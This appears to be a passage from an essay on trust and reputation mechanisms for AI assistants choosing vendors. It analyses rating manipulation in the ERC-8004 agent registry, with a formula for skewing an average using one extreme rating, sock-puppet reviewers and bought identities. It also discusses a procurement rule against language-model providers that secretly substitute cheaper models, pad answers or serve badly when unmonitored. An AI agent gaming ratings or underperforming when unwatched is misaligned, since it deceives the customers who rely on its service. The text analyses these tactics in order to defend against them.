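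An assistant can impose dues on new vendors by giving them less exposure. Suppose an established vendor earns £100 a month from recommendations and a new one earns £50. An established vendor that lies earns an extra £300 before customers complain, then changes its name. The new name costs it £50 a month in lost business, so the assistant has to limit newcomers' exposure for more than six months to make the lie unprofitable. In the terms of the deterrence condition for audits, this lost business is the penalty, but honest newcomers also bear it.

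Entry fees would let the assistant trust newcomers at once, but they exclude anyone who expects to gain less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick also propose identifiers that each person can obtain only once in each community. A certificate provider would enforce that limit, and encryption would keep the holder's real identity private. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines verified pseudonyms as a response to harassment and fake accounts. Companies need less privacy than people in a support group, so an assistant could attach records to company registration numbers, although an owner can form another company.

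Vendors can also put pressure on the people who rate them. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, an online purchase went wrong by accident, and the seller sent the buyer a check for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

### One rating against 1,552

AI agents already have a public rating system with few safeguards. ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company runs. It lets agents from different organizations look one another up before doing business. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 173,473 registered agents and more than 150,000 ratings in ERC-8004 records from three blockchains up to mid-May.

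Reviewers can enter almost any number, partly because some of them record revenue or response times instead of a score out of 100. One record can therefore move an agent's plain average to any value. If *n* ratings average *m*, a reviewer who wants the average to be *t* enters

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. According to the specification, users should choose which reviewers to count instead of averaging everyone's ratings, but the services meant to vouch for reviewers do not exist yet.

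Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick but would not protect most agents, because they have so few ratings. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one rating of 100 to raise its average to 90. The median agent with scores of this kind also needs just one perfect rating to reach 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, submitting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents in payments.

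The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a second account and rate them from there. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues traced where the reviewers' accounts got their first funds and flagged groups that shared a source. The flagged accounts made up 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74% on Ethereum and 91% on Base. Sharing a source of funds doesn't prove coordination, but many of the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels from one agent to the next.

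Removing the flagged ratings left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. Among agents that still had ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An assistant that corrected only for inflated praise would miss the artificially lowered scores.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, asking for evidence of a real transaction, and limiting each reviewer's influence (one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times). To control a median, an attacker has to supply about half of the ratings, which is only a few because the agents averaged two to seven ratings each. Requiring evidence of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but a vendor could pay itself through a second account and lose only the fees.

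Guo and colleagues' mechanism avoids some of these problems because the platform keeps the record itself and accepts no outside ratings. A vendor could still try to improve its record by sending the assistant questions that the vendor's page answers well.

ERC-8004 also makes an agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings stay attached to the identity, so someone can buy a good record without having earned it.

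### Sending business to whoever serves well

An assistant that repeatedly needs the same service can skip ratings and measure the service itself. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) design a rule for this in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*. Their providers sell access to language models, and they can cheat by secretly substituting a cheaper model or by padding answers to increase the bill. The customer announces the rule in advance, then divides its queries into four phases:

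1. It sends every provider the same number of test queries and measures the value of the answers minus their price.
2. It sends most of the remaining queries to the best performer, on condition that the average value doesn't fall noticeably below what the second-best provider offered in the tests.
3. If the best performer meets this condition, it gets a further batch of queries without any monitoring. The other providers get a batch too.
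4. Each provider gets a last unmonitored batch, whose size depends on its test results in a way that makes honesty in the tests the best policy.

Cao and colleagues expect providers to serve as badly as they can in the last two phases, which are their reward for behaving well earlier. This does little harm when there are many queries. With a million queries, each provider gets about 4,000 in the test phase.

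The rule guarantees the customer roughly the value of the second-best provider's honest service. The best provider has no reason to offer much more, because it only has to match the customer's next-best option. Cao and colleagues prove that no rule of this general kind can also guarantee the customer a fixed share of the gap between the second-best provider and the best. The customer's protection therefore comes largely from having two good providers.

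In a simulation of a million queries about a type of network problem, three providers could each use any of three real models. The strongest provider earned the most by being honest in the tests and then supplying second-best service. It received about 87% of the queries and gave the customer roughly three-quarters of the value that complete honesty would have provided.

The rule fails if the top two providers collude, since the second-best could perform badly in the tests to lower the standard the best has to meet. The rule also needs a customer that can judge each answer as it arrives and will receive many more answers.

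The treasurer will buy accounting software only once. An assistant that advises thousands of charities could spread the phases across them, but the charities in the unmonitored phases would get poor software so others could get good software. The assistant would also have to wait for results. A charity may not discover until the end of its financial year that its software can't produce the regulator's annual return, and by then the vendor may have changed the product or sold the company.
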